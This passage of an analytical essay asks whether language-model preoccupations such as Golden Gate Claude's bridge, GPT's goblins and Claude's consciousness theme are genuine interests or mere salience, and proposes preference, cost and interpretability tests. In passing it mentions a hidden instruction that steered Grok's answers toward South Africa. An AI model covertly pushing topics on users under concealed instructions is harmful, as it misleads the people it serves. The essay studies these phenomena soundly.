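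Other patients take up art. *Dopamine and the Biology of Creativity* describes a woman whose painting became an addiction on a high dose of the agonist pramipexole. She bought materials compulsively and was eventually hospitalized. After brain surgery allowed her doctors to reduce her medication, her creative work, now mostly sculpture, remained rich, and she found it calmer and more satisfying. Her case may be unusual. *Creative thinking and cognitive estimation in Parkinson’s disease* reports on eleven patients whose art had begun or increased with dopamine treatment. A year after surgery, with medication down by 68%, only one was still creative. But a drug-induced pursuit need not be harmful. *Impulse Control Disorders and Dopamine-Related Creativity* describes ten patients who began making art on these drugs, with a positive effect on their lives.

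Drugs that act on the same chemical system can leave one person with a real interest in vacuum cleaners and another with hours of sorting that he doesn't enjoy. We can't tell which kind of fixation someone has just from knowing that a drug caused it. We have to look at what the person seeks out, enjoys and chooses.

### A real interest that is not one's own

Some people may feel that an induced interest doesn't fully belong to the person who has it. In *Deep Brain Stimulation, Authenticity and Value*, Pugh, Maslen and Savulescu (2017) call a trait or value authentic if it is part of a person's true self, which consists of values and rational beliefs that fit together and last. On their view, a person can change radically and stay authentic if the change makes sense in light of something he already valued. Ebenezer Scrooge, for example, gives up being a miser because the ghosts show him that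 he will die alone and despised, and he already cared about that.

They contrast this with a 70-year-old man who became hypersexual as a side effect of deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease. Once his partner had satisfied him, he returned to his normal self and realised that he had been unable to control urges he did not want. The urges were inauthentic because they clashed with his values, but nobody would deny that he had them.

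Whether an interest is authentic and whether it exists are therefore separate questions. If the clamp gave Claude an interest in the bridge that clashed with everything else it did, this would be a reason to call the interest alien to Claude, but not to deny that it existed. Pugh and colleagues are writing about people with long histories, and it is much less clear what a chatbot's lasting values would be. The claim that a spontaneous preoccupation reveals what a model is really like is stronger than the claim that the model has an interest, and it needs evidence about how the interest fits with the rest of the model's behaviour.

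### Choices and values behind the words

The premise that the case for spontaneous interests rests on the same signs is also open to challenge. A clamp fixes one feature, but reinforcement learning can adjust all of a model's weights based on the results of long tasks, so it could connect a subject to what the model chooses and avoids. Such a model might choose an essay about bridges over an equally easy one about tax, and its warm words would be a small part of a larger pattern of behavior.

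This is a good reason not to assume that every preoccupation works like a clamp. But it describes what training could do, and the published evidence about actual preoccupations consists mostly of words. The evidence for Mark Fisher is a few mentions and an eager remark, and the evidence for the goblins is a frequent metaphor. If a model were shown to give up something it otherwise preferred in order to work on its subject, the premise would be false for that model and the argument would no longer apply to it. Until then, the argument still counts against inferring an interest from words alone.

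Steering can also change a model's choices and values. Templeton and colleagues report using features to change Claude's preferences and stated goals as well as its demeanour. *VISPA* (2026) steers models towards particular values with little damage to the text, whose perplexity rose from 13.98 without steering to 16.05 with it. In tests by Bas and Novak, steering matched or beat instructions for personality traits (90.8 against 87.9 for the same model), but it did far worse at imitating public figures such as Marie Curie (51.4 against 89.1). They suggest that steering is good at amplifying dispositions already active in a model and bad at supplying knowledge.

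A defender of the argument cannot keep answering new signs of interest by showing that steering can produce them too. Suppose researchers steered a model so thoroughly that it gave something up to choose bridge-related tasks, asked good questions about bridges and found new ways to return to them when a user objected. The first premise would then cover a much more impressive set of signs, but it would be hard to insist that the steered model had no interest, because it would resemble Mr. B. far more than Golden Gate Claude. The argument works for mentions, warmth and avowals because a model can produce those without the other signs.

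### How much the signs are worth

People would more likely say that warm and frequent mentions of a topic make an interest in it probable than that they prove one. This weaker claim is compatible with the conclusion that the signs do not *establish* an interest. Similarly, a high thermometer reading is still a good reason to suspect a fever, even though a boy can fake the reading with a lamp. How good a reason it is depends on how often readings are faked.

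Bayes' theorem states this exactly. Write I for the hypothesis that the model has an interest in a certain subject, and S for the three signs together:

P(I | S) = P(S | I) · P(I) / [P(S | I) · P(I) + P(S | not I) · P(not I)]

P(I), the prior, is the probability of an interest before anyone has looked for the signs. The numbers that follow are invented. Suppose that in 200 of 1,000 pairs of a model and a subject, the model is interested in the subject, a prior of 0.2, and that the signs appear in 80% of the pairs with an interest and 10% of those without. The signs then appear in 160 pairs with an interest and 80 without, so the probability that a model showing the signs has an interest is 160 in 240, or 67%.

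Now suppose we conclude from Golden Gate Claude that the signs appear much more easily than we thought, and that 50% of pairs without an interest show them. The probability of an interest falls to 29%. But someone might reply that such strong amplification hardly ever occurs naturally, so the demonstration should raise our original figure only a little, say to 15%. The probability of an interest is then 57%.

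| Pairs without an interest that show the signs | Signs with interest | Signs without interest | Probability of interest, given the signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 160 | 80 | 67% |
| 15% | 160 | 120 | 57% |
| 50% | 160 | 400 | 29% |

Even in the bottom row, the signs raise the probability of an interest from 20% to 29%. They would stop being evidence only if they were equally common with and without an interest.

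Doubts about whether Golden Gate Claude lacked an interest make little difference to the result. Suppose we are 90% sure it lacked one, and we use the 50% figure if it lacked one and the original 10% if it had one. The weighted average is then 46%, and the probability of an interest given the signs is 30% instead of 29%. Someone who wants to resist the argument would do better to dispute how often the signs occur in ordinary models.

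The prior also matters a great deal, and 0.2 is high for any one subject. A model can talk about many thousands of things, and before reading its transcripts we would not have given Mark Fisher a one in five chance of being among its interests. With a prior of 0.01 and the original 10% figure, the signs raise the probability only to about 7%. When there are so many possible subjects, it is not surprising that a few show the signs even though the model has no interest in them.

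### How often does mere salience look like interest?

The Golden Gate Claude demonstration tells us what tends to happen once a concept is extremely salient. To find out how often the signs appear without an interest, we also need to know how often concepts become that salient in ordinary use. Call q the share of pairs without an interest in which the subject is nevertheless strongly salient, for whatever reason. Suppose (again with invented numbers) that the signs appear in 90% of those pairs and in 10% of the rest. Then

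P(S | not I) = 0.9q + 0.1(1 − q) = 0.1 + 0.8q

The 15% figure corresponds to a q of about 6%, and the 50% figure to a q of 50%. Two people who agree completely about what the clamp did could still choose different rows of the table because they disagree about q.

The strength of the steering suggests that q is low. Anthropic's example steered the bridge feature to ten times its recorded maximum, and even the Eiffel Tower feature needed about twice its maximum. *Why Steering Works* (2026) assumes that training confines a model's activity to a small part of its possible states, and that strong steering pushes the activity outside that part. If so, no ordinary conversation puts a model in quite the state that Golden Gate Claude was in. The bridge feature is often weakly active, but mostly on text to which the bridge is irrelevant, as the forum post *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity*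 argues.

However, a model can return to a subject without a feature being clamped at ten times its maximum. Higher probabilities for the relevant words are enough, and other causes can raise them. Without any clamping, OpenAI's reward made mentions of goblins common, a hidden instruction led Grok to talk about South Africa, and feedback between two copies of ChatGPT led them to promote meatballs enthusiastically. Setting q low because clamping is unnatural therefore overlooks the other causes of salience.

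These other cases tend to show fewer of the signs, which lowers the figure again. Goblins kept coming up, but there was little sign that the model claimed to care about them, and Grok's answers about South Africa hardly read as fond. The conversations between copies of Claude Opus 4 had repetition, warmth and claims of wonder, but we can't simply count them as a case of signs without an interest, because whether the models had an interest is the point in dispute. Finding a strongly active feature in a model also wouldn't prove that the concept is merely salient. We should expect the concept to be salient in a model with an interest too, just as a woman who loves bridges thinks about them a lot.

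Nobody has a good estimate of q. The known cases drew attention because they were funny or alarming, and nobody has counted the subjects that training, prompts and feedback have made salient without anyone noticing. The 29% and the 57% are both consistent with current evidence.

### Why intention needs more from the start

Repeatedly mentioning a topic is weak evidence of an intention to discuss it, even before we consider steering. People often bring up things they never set out to discuss. And someone who intends to bring a dinner conversation around to his new boat may not mention boats for an hour, to avoid being obvious.

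Suppose the prior probability that a model intends to raise a subject is 5%, and that it mentions the subject repeatedly in 60% of cases with that intention and 40% of cases without it. Repeated mentions then raise the probability of an intention only to about 7%. If we revise the 40% figure to 50% because of Golden Gate Claude, the probability falls only slightly, to about 6%, because the mentions were already weak evidence.

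A model's statement such as "I meant to bring it up" is weaker evidence of an intention than it seems, since injecting a concept can make a model claim a planted word as its own. A sign that the subject governs the model's choice of means would help more. If a model finds a new and effective way back to its subject after a user blocks the old one, and this happens in 50% of cases with an intention and 2% without, the probability of an intention would rise from 5% to about 57%. Golden Gate Claude's clumsiness in the bridge game gives no strong reason to raise the 2%, but a constant push could have produced its hints. If lucky accidents of this kind raise the 2% to 10%, the probability of an intention is only about 21%. The strength of the evidence therefore depends heavily on whether the model could have found the new route without adjusting to the obstacle.

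## Tests that could tell an interest from a merely salient concept

Counting how often a model mentions a topic can't tell an interest from a merely salient concept, because either would lead to many mentions. Better evidence comes from what the model chooses, what it gives up and what it tries to find out, and its internal activity may help too. Most of these tests also have to rule out the possibility that the answer depends on an incidental feature of the question, such as which option came first.

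### Choosing the subject when something else is just as easy

The simplest test is to offer a model two tasks, labeled "A" and "B", and have it do the one it picks. If the model is interested in bridges, it should usually choose to write an essay about bridges over an equally long and easy essay about tax. If bridges are merely salient, words about bridges become more probable, but the model answers with a letter that has nothing to do with bridges, so it should choose each essay about half the time.

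When a model chooses between lettered options, a salient concept could make an essay about bridges seem more relevant and so make the model more likely to pick its letter. Researchers could guard against this by mentioning bridges in both options, for example by letting the model choose between writing a page about bridges and deleting every mention of bridges from a page. Salience should then favour neither task. Repeating the test with tax in place of bridges would show whether the model simply prefers writing to deleting.

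Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, tested 20 unsteered models from ten providers. In one experiment, each model saw 900 pairs of questions and had to choose one question from each pair and answer it. The questions came from ten categories of 20 each. Quora users had written the questions in nine of the categories. For the tenth, called "leisure", the researchers let models write freely and then used a language model to work out questions that would produce similar texts.

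The free writing was strikingly uniform. Another model labelled 336 of 400 essays "contemplative", and the most common themes were memory and attention. When it came to choosing, nearly every model preferred the leisure questions to all the other categories. Wang and colleagues report preferences as Elo scores, a scale borrowed from chess, on which an option that is d points ahead wins with probability

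1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

The gap between a model's favourite and least favourite category was typically over 600 points, so the model would choose the favourite about 97% of the time.

What models write about when left alone also predicts what they choose to work on, which we could not have learned from mentions alone. But the leisure questions differed from the others in more than subject. A language model wrote them, and the models in this study preferred well-written questions. The models also strongly avoided questions whose honest answers would be unwelcome, and a question about the nature of memory rarely has an unwelcome answer. Some of the preference for leisure questions may have little to do with their subjects.

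Anthropic has run similar tests for its system cards. According to *Task Preferences*, a set of third-party notes on the Mythos Preview card, the company had models choose between two tasks at a time from a set of 3,600 synthetic tasks. The best predictors of their choices were how helpful, harmless and difficult the tasks were. Mythos Preview's choices correlated with difficulty more strongly than any other model's in the comparison, and it was the first model to show a significant preference for tasks that involve a lot of autonomous exploration.

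As Wang and colleagues point out, the Claude cards cover only five such dimensions, the fifth being urgency. These dimensions describe the kind of work a model prefers, not the subject, but a test of subject preferences has to hold them constant. If Mythos Preview chose a hard essay on Mark Fisher over an easy one on tax, its preference for difficulty would be enough to explain the choice.

A model might also choose a subject to please the user. *Social Priors* (2026) describes a way to check this, in which the model chooses between two tasks or declines both. Each task appears in several versions. In one a user needs the result, in another nobody will read it, and in a third the model does the task for its own interest. The paper uses creative and tedious tasks, but the same design would work for testing an interest in bridges. A model with that interest should still choose to write about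 bridges when nobody will read the essay.

### Making the subject cost something

People usually put up with some trouble for a subject that interests them, but only up to a point. A test can therefore attach a drawback to choosing the subject and increase it in steps. If the model has an interest, it should keep choosing the subject when the drawback is small and give it up when the drawback is large. Salience alone gives no reason to expect this pattern. The model might not choose the subject even when there is no drawback, or strong steering might bring the subject back however large the drawback is. Choosing the subject despite some drawback is therefore rather weak evidence of an interest.

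Tagliabue and Dung (2025), in *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, first asked three Claude models what they would like to talk about, then let them explore a virtual environment with four rooms, each containing 20 letters from users. The letters in one room were about subjects the model had named, which for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 included consciousness. The other rooms had coding problems, repetitive tasks and criticism of the model. Every session began with a tour that showed the model what was in each room before it chose.

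In the free condition, the model could enter any room freely. In the cost condition, it had 200 coins. After its fourth letter, it had to pay 20 coins to enter the room with its own subjects, 2 to enter the room with the criticism, and 10 to enter either of the others. In the reward condition, the model earned coins for entering rooms, including 20 for the one with the criticism and 2 for the one with its own subjects. Each model had ten sessions in each condition. The table gives the average share of letters that the model read in the room with its own subjects.

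| Model | Free | Entry costs coins | Entry earns coins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 42% | 36% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55% | 28% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 26% | 27% | 19% |

A model with no preference would read about 25% of its letters in each room. In the free condition, the two Claude 4 models clearly favoured the subjects they had named, while Sonnet 3.7 did not. But the other rooms offered only code, chores and insults, so the models may just have been drawn to pleasant conversation. Another room with friendly letters about gardening would have shown whether it was that or the subjects themselves.

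The effect of cost is harder to interpret. Tagliabue and Dung argue that a share near 25% still indicates a strong preference when the room costs ten times as much as the cheapest one. But the coins could only buy entry, and in every session for which the paper gives a final balance, Opus 4 had at least 128 of its 200 coins left. A model could also keep reading in the room after paying once.

The shares also include the four letters the model read before it knew the prices. Depending on which rooms those letters came from, Opus 4's share after the prices appeared could have been between about 17% and about 48%. Tagliabue and Dung acknowledge that they don't know what the coins meant to the models. The coins did matter to Sonnet 3.7, which repeatedly entered and left the criticism room and collected an average of 1,150 coins per session.

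Requiring tedious work might be a better way to test how strongly a model prefers a topic. Wang and colleagues let models choose between two versions of the same task, one twice as long as the other. At similar lengths of output, most models chose the shorter version more often when the task was tedious, such as converting temperatures, than when it was creative, such as writing metaphors. More capable models showed this difference more strongly. A researcher could therefore offer a model either a question about bridges with 40 temperature conversions or a question about tax with 20, then add conversions to the bridge question until the model switches to tax. The model would actually have to do the conversions, so the tradeoff would not be hypothetical.

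Anthropic also tested how Mythos Preview trades off interventions for its own welfare against the values it was trained to have. This comes closer to measuring what the model would give up than a choice between two tasks does, but it concerns how Anthropic treats the model rather than the model's interest in a subject.

### The same choice in different words

If a model picks bridges only when they are option A, its choices don't show an interest in bridges. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) treats a choice that flips with the order or labels of the options as a response to surface form, not a preference. It tested 30 models on choices between short-term and long-term options. The effect of order varied with the time span and, for the Claude models, was largest at 20 to 50 years.

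Researchers can separate the effect of position from that of preference by showing each pair in both orders. Models of the kind that Wang and colleagues fitted assume that

log-odds of choosing the first option = u₁ − u₂ + α

Here u₁ and u₂ are the model's utilities for the first and second options, and α is its bias towards the first option. Suppose a model chooses the bridge essay 95% of the time when it comes first and 45% of the time when it comes second. The log-odds of choosing the essay are then 2.94 and −0.20. Half their difference is the position bias, 1.57, and half their sum is the preference for the essay, 1.37. Without the bias, the model would choose the bridge essay about 80% of the time.

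The bias is often large. In the Quora experiment, six of the 20 models had a bias strong enough to make them choose the same position at least 76% of the time between two equally attractive questions. The bias can also reverse a finding. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) measured how training on collections of opinions changed models' answers. In most cases, reversing the order of the options reversed the direction of the measured change.

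Asking a model the same question many times makes the measurement more precise but doesn't remove bias caused by the wording. *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (2026) compared 50 ways of asking models which of two things they prefer. Wordings that favoured the first option when the choice was between names tended to do the same for cities.

A model can answer one version of a question consistently and still answer differently when the wording changes, as Tagliabue and Dung's second experiment shows. They gave models a 42-item questionnaire about well-being, scored from 42 to 294, and ran it 20 times for most conditions. Opus 4 averaged about 178 and varied little between runs, with a standard deviation of about 5. When the researchers merely asked it to put its answer in a code block, the average rose to 204.

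The subject a model names as its favourite can change with the wording of the question, even when both wordings sound like an invitation to name one's interests. When Tagliabue and Dung asked Opus 4 what it would most like to talk about if it could choose anything, "consciousness" was the most common keyword, with a count of 74 across 100 replies. When they invited it to feel free to talk about anything it wanted, "liminal" came first with 31, and "consciousness" was not among the ten most common keywords.

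Some changes in wording alter a model's individual choices without changing its general priorities. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) had models choose between patients who needed a transplant. Swapping the patients' positions or presenting the cases in a different order changed some of the choices, but did not clearly change how much weight the models gave to attributes such as age or drinking. A model could likewise have a stable leaning towards bridges and still give different answers to two versions of a question with closely matched options. A single flipped choice is therefore a reason to collect more choices, across many wordings.

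Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for such a general pattern. They had 23 models compare pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot, showing each pair in both orders and combining the answers. They then counted cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. Random choices would produce cycles in 25% of sets of three outcomes, because two of the eight possible results are cycles. In the largest models, the rate was below 1%. Wang and colleagues also found fewer cycles in more capable models when the models had to perform the tasks they chose. For occupational tasks, however, the trend was no longer significant once the researchers excluded models with a strong position bias.

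The low rate of cycles is good evidence that the choices are not random, but weak evidence of what they are based on. Any rule that gives each option a single score and picks the higher one will avoid cycles, including a rule that always picks the option with the most salient subject. Steering with a constant clamp might also produce very stable choices. Unstable choices are therefore stronger evidence against an interest than stable choices are for one.

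Even instability has another possible explanation. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) proposes that one model can contain several rankings, each coherent by itself. Suppose a model behaves like one of three characters, equally often. The first ranks bridges above goblins and goblins above tax, the second ranks goblins above tax and tax above bridges, and the third ranks tax above bridges and bridges above goblins. The model then prefers bridges to goblins, goblins to tax, and tax to bridges, each two thirds of the time. Its overall preferences are circular even though each character has a clear favourite. If this is what happens, researchers should hold the character fixed when they test for an interest.

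It also matters whether the choice is real or hypothetical. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) compares the preferences that models state in general with the choices they make in more detailed scenarios, such as choosing between two treatment programmes. Wang and colleagues object that these scenarios were still hypothetical. The pet parrot was hypothetical too, since no model was going to receive one.

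### Mentioning it only where it fits

An interested speaker can usually tell when a subject is relevant, whereas salience should raise the odds of a mention by about the same factor in every setting. A researcher can test for this difference by comparing the model with a similar one that lacks the preoccupation and calculating the odds ratio for a mention in several settings. This test is more exact than asking whether the mentions seem appropriate.

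In the earlier invented example, steering multiplied the odds of mentioning the bridge by 20 on every topic, so the bridge came up in about 1 in 500 answers about income tax instead of 1 in 10,000. A model that was interested in the bridge but brought it up only where it was relevant might show the same rise in answers about holidays in California and no rise in answers about tax. The researcher needs many tax answers to see the difference, because even in 1,000 of them the steered model would mention the bridge only about twice, and the interested model probably not at all.

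Many things besides an interest can lead a model to raise a subject only when it is relevant. OpenAI's instructions for GPT-5.5 in Codex prohibited mentioning goblins unless they were relevant, and according to Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’*, this instruction appeared twice in the prompt. A model that obeyed it would look selective even if it had no interest in goblins. The test can also miss real interests, since many people who are interested in trains talk about them when they aren't relevant.

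### Trying to find out more

If a model is interested in bridges, it should look for information about them that it doesn't have, and what it finds should affect what it looks for next. A merely salient concept might put "Golden Gate Bridge" into every search query, but there is no reason to expect the queries to build on the answers. The clearest sign of mere salience would be that the model keeps searching for the bridge's height after it has read the figure.

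Wang and colleagues came close to this test when they gave each model 20 sessions of "free time" with a web browser and a command line. GPT-5.4 tended to read astronomy news, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro drifted towards mathematical pictures such as the Mandelbrot set. Their activities were quite different even though the models had written very similar essays about memory and silence. Evidently, a model with tools does not always spend its time on the subjects that recur in its free writing.

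Reading astronomy news looks like curiosity, and it goes beyond what Golden Gate Claude did for its bridge. But the model may have been doing what it expects someone with a browser and free time to do. The sessions lasted at most ten turns, which is little time to see whether one discovery leads to another. In a stricter test, researchers could remove one paragraph from an article about bridges and one from an equally good article about tax, then let the model use a single step to recover either. The missing paragraphs should contain facts too recent for the model to have learned in training, or it might have no reason to look.

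### Whether the concept is active before the first mention

Internal tests could show whether a concept is active in a model before the subject comes up. If a goblin feature becomes active only just before the word "goblin", the model may just be about to use the word in a metaphor. If the feature is active from the start of a conversation about ovens, the concept is more persistently salient. An interest does not require constant activity, since people who love bridges spend most of the day thinking about something else. Early activity is therefore evidence of salience, but it does not show whether the model also has an interest.

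Weak activity is also easy to find by accident. Suppose a feature is weakly active on 2% of all tokens for no particular reason. If we treat the tokens as independent, the chance of finding it active at least once in the 50 tokens before a mention is

1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 64%

The researcher therefore needs to examine similar conversations in which the mention never comes.

The strength of a feature's activity can at least help identify steering. A feature's recorded maximum comes from ordinary text, so a reading of ten times that maximum, as in the bridge demonstration, suggests that someone has intervened. A reading within the normal range is compatible with an interest, a habit of speech or a conversation about bridges.

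Looking at how the model evaluates the subject may be more useful. Gilg and colleagues found a preference vector in Gemma that predicts which tasks the model will choose. To check that the vector did not just reflect what the tasks were about, they fitted the same kind of predictor to a text encoder, which represents the content of a text but makes no choices. Gemma's vector reversed its ranking of harmless and harmful tasks when the model played an evil character, but the encoder's predictor still ranked the harmless ones higher. The content of the text was apparently not enough to produce the reversal.

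A researcher could use this method to test whether tasks about bridges score higher than matched tasks about tax, by a wider margin than the encoder predicts. Salience alone gives no reason to expect such a gap. But the vector also separates true statements from false ones, so a high score might mean something other than liking.

According to *Section 5* of the third-party notes, Anthropic reported that the preferences Mythos Preview expressed correlated with its internal representations of emotions. This makes the preferences look less like empty words. But the correlation could also arise because a subject that people write about happily activates the concept of happiness and prompts a happy answer.

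### Suppressing the concept

Researchers can also clamp a feature to zero and see what disappears. Suppose a model often mentions bridges and usually chooses tasks about them. If the mentions stop but the model still chooses the bridge tasks, that feature's salience can't be producing the choices. This would be fairly good evidence of something more than salience, unless other features still represent the subject strongly enough to have the same effect. Autoencoders often split a subject between several features and miss part of the model's activity.

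If setting the bridge feature to zero stops the model from both mentioning bridges and choosing tasks about them, the result does little to show whether the model had an interest in bridges or the concept was merely salient. The choices could stop in either case, because an interest in bridges also needs a representation of bridges. With the feature at zero, the model might be unable to tell which task is about bridges. Similarly, a woman who loses the ability to recognise faces may still love her husband but walk past him at a party because she doesn't know which man he is.

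The researcher should at least check that the model can still identify which task is about bridges. A gentler and better intervention would be to cap the feature, rather than set it to zero, at the level that the same text produces in a similar model without the preoccupation. A task about bridges would then still activate the concept normally, but a question about tax would not. If excess salience was the only cause, stray mentions of bridges and choices of bridge tasks should both fall to ordinary levels. If the model had an interest, the stray mentions might stop while it kept choosing the bridge tasks.

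The opposite experiment would leave the concept unchanged and lower the model's evaluation of the subject. Gilg and colleagues made Gemma avoid a harmless task by subtracting the preference vector from the task's tokens. If the same subtraction stopped a model from choosing bridge tasks but not from mentioning bridges, its choices and mentions would have at least partly separate causes.

### Tracing the habit to a reward or to data

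Finding the origin of a preoccupation can show what training encouraged. OpenAI traced its models' frequent mentions of goblins to a reward for a playful style and to training examples that repeated the word. Rewarding playful answers can encourage a model to write the word, but it doesn't obviously encourage the model to choose tasks about goblins or learn about their folklore. An interest would be more plausible if training had rewarded models for finding out new facts about goblins over long tasks.

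The case of Mr. B. and Johnny Cash suggests that a known cause doesn't count against an interest. The test is whether the cause produced choices, effort and curiosity as well as words. To be confident about the cause, researchers would ideally train the same model again without the suspected reward or data and see whether the habit still appears.

The lack of a known cause is not evidence of an interest either. Wang and colleagues call many of the preferences they found "emergent" because the goals of training do not easily explain them. The models avoided tedious work, for example, even though developers often reward them for doing it. But the researchers had no access to versions of the models from before their final training, so they could not check whether the preferences were already there. A preference for contemplative questions might come from human writing, since people who can choose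 any subject seldom write about routine tasks such as sorting lists.

### The bridge, the goblins and Claude's recurring themes

The table applies these tests to the three cases, with consciousness as the main recurring theme in Claude's conversations. "Shown" means published evidence supports the result in that row, and "not shown" means the available evidence does not support it. "Untested" means the published accounts describe no suitable test. In the rows on early activity and on the cause, a "shown" result is evidence of how a preoccupation works and does not count in favour of an interest.

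In the table, the goblins get "not shown" for choice because GPT-5.5 never named them when asked in the small forum test what it would like to discuss. Claude gets "not shown" for cost because the coins were worth so little, and for stability because Opus 4's favourite subjects changed with the wording. Claude also gets "not shown" for relevance, because Anthropic saw the bliss state even in some tests where Claude had a task to do, and for curiosity, because pairs of Claude models soon dropped the questions they had set themselves.

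| Test | Golden Gate Bridge | Goblins | Consciousness in Claude's conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses it over other subjects | Untested | Not shown | Shown (Opus 4 and Sonnet 4) |
| Accepts a real cost for it | Untested | Untested | Not shown |
| Choice survives rewording, reordering and repetition | Untested | Untested | Not shown |
| Raises it only where it fits | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown |
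| Seeks new information about it | Not shown | Untested | Not shown |
| Concept is active before the first mention | Shown (by the clamp) | Untested | Untested |
| Choices survive when the concept is suppressed | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| Researchers have traced the cause | Shown (the clamp) | Shown (reward and training data) | Not shown |
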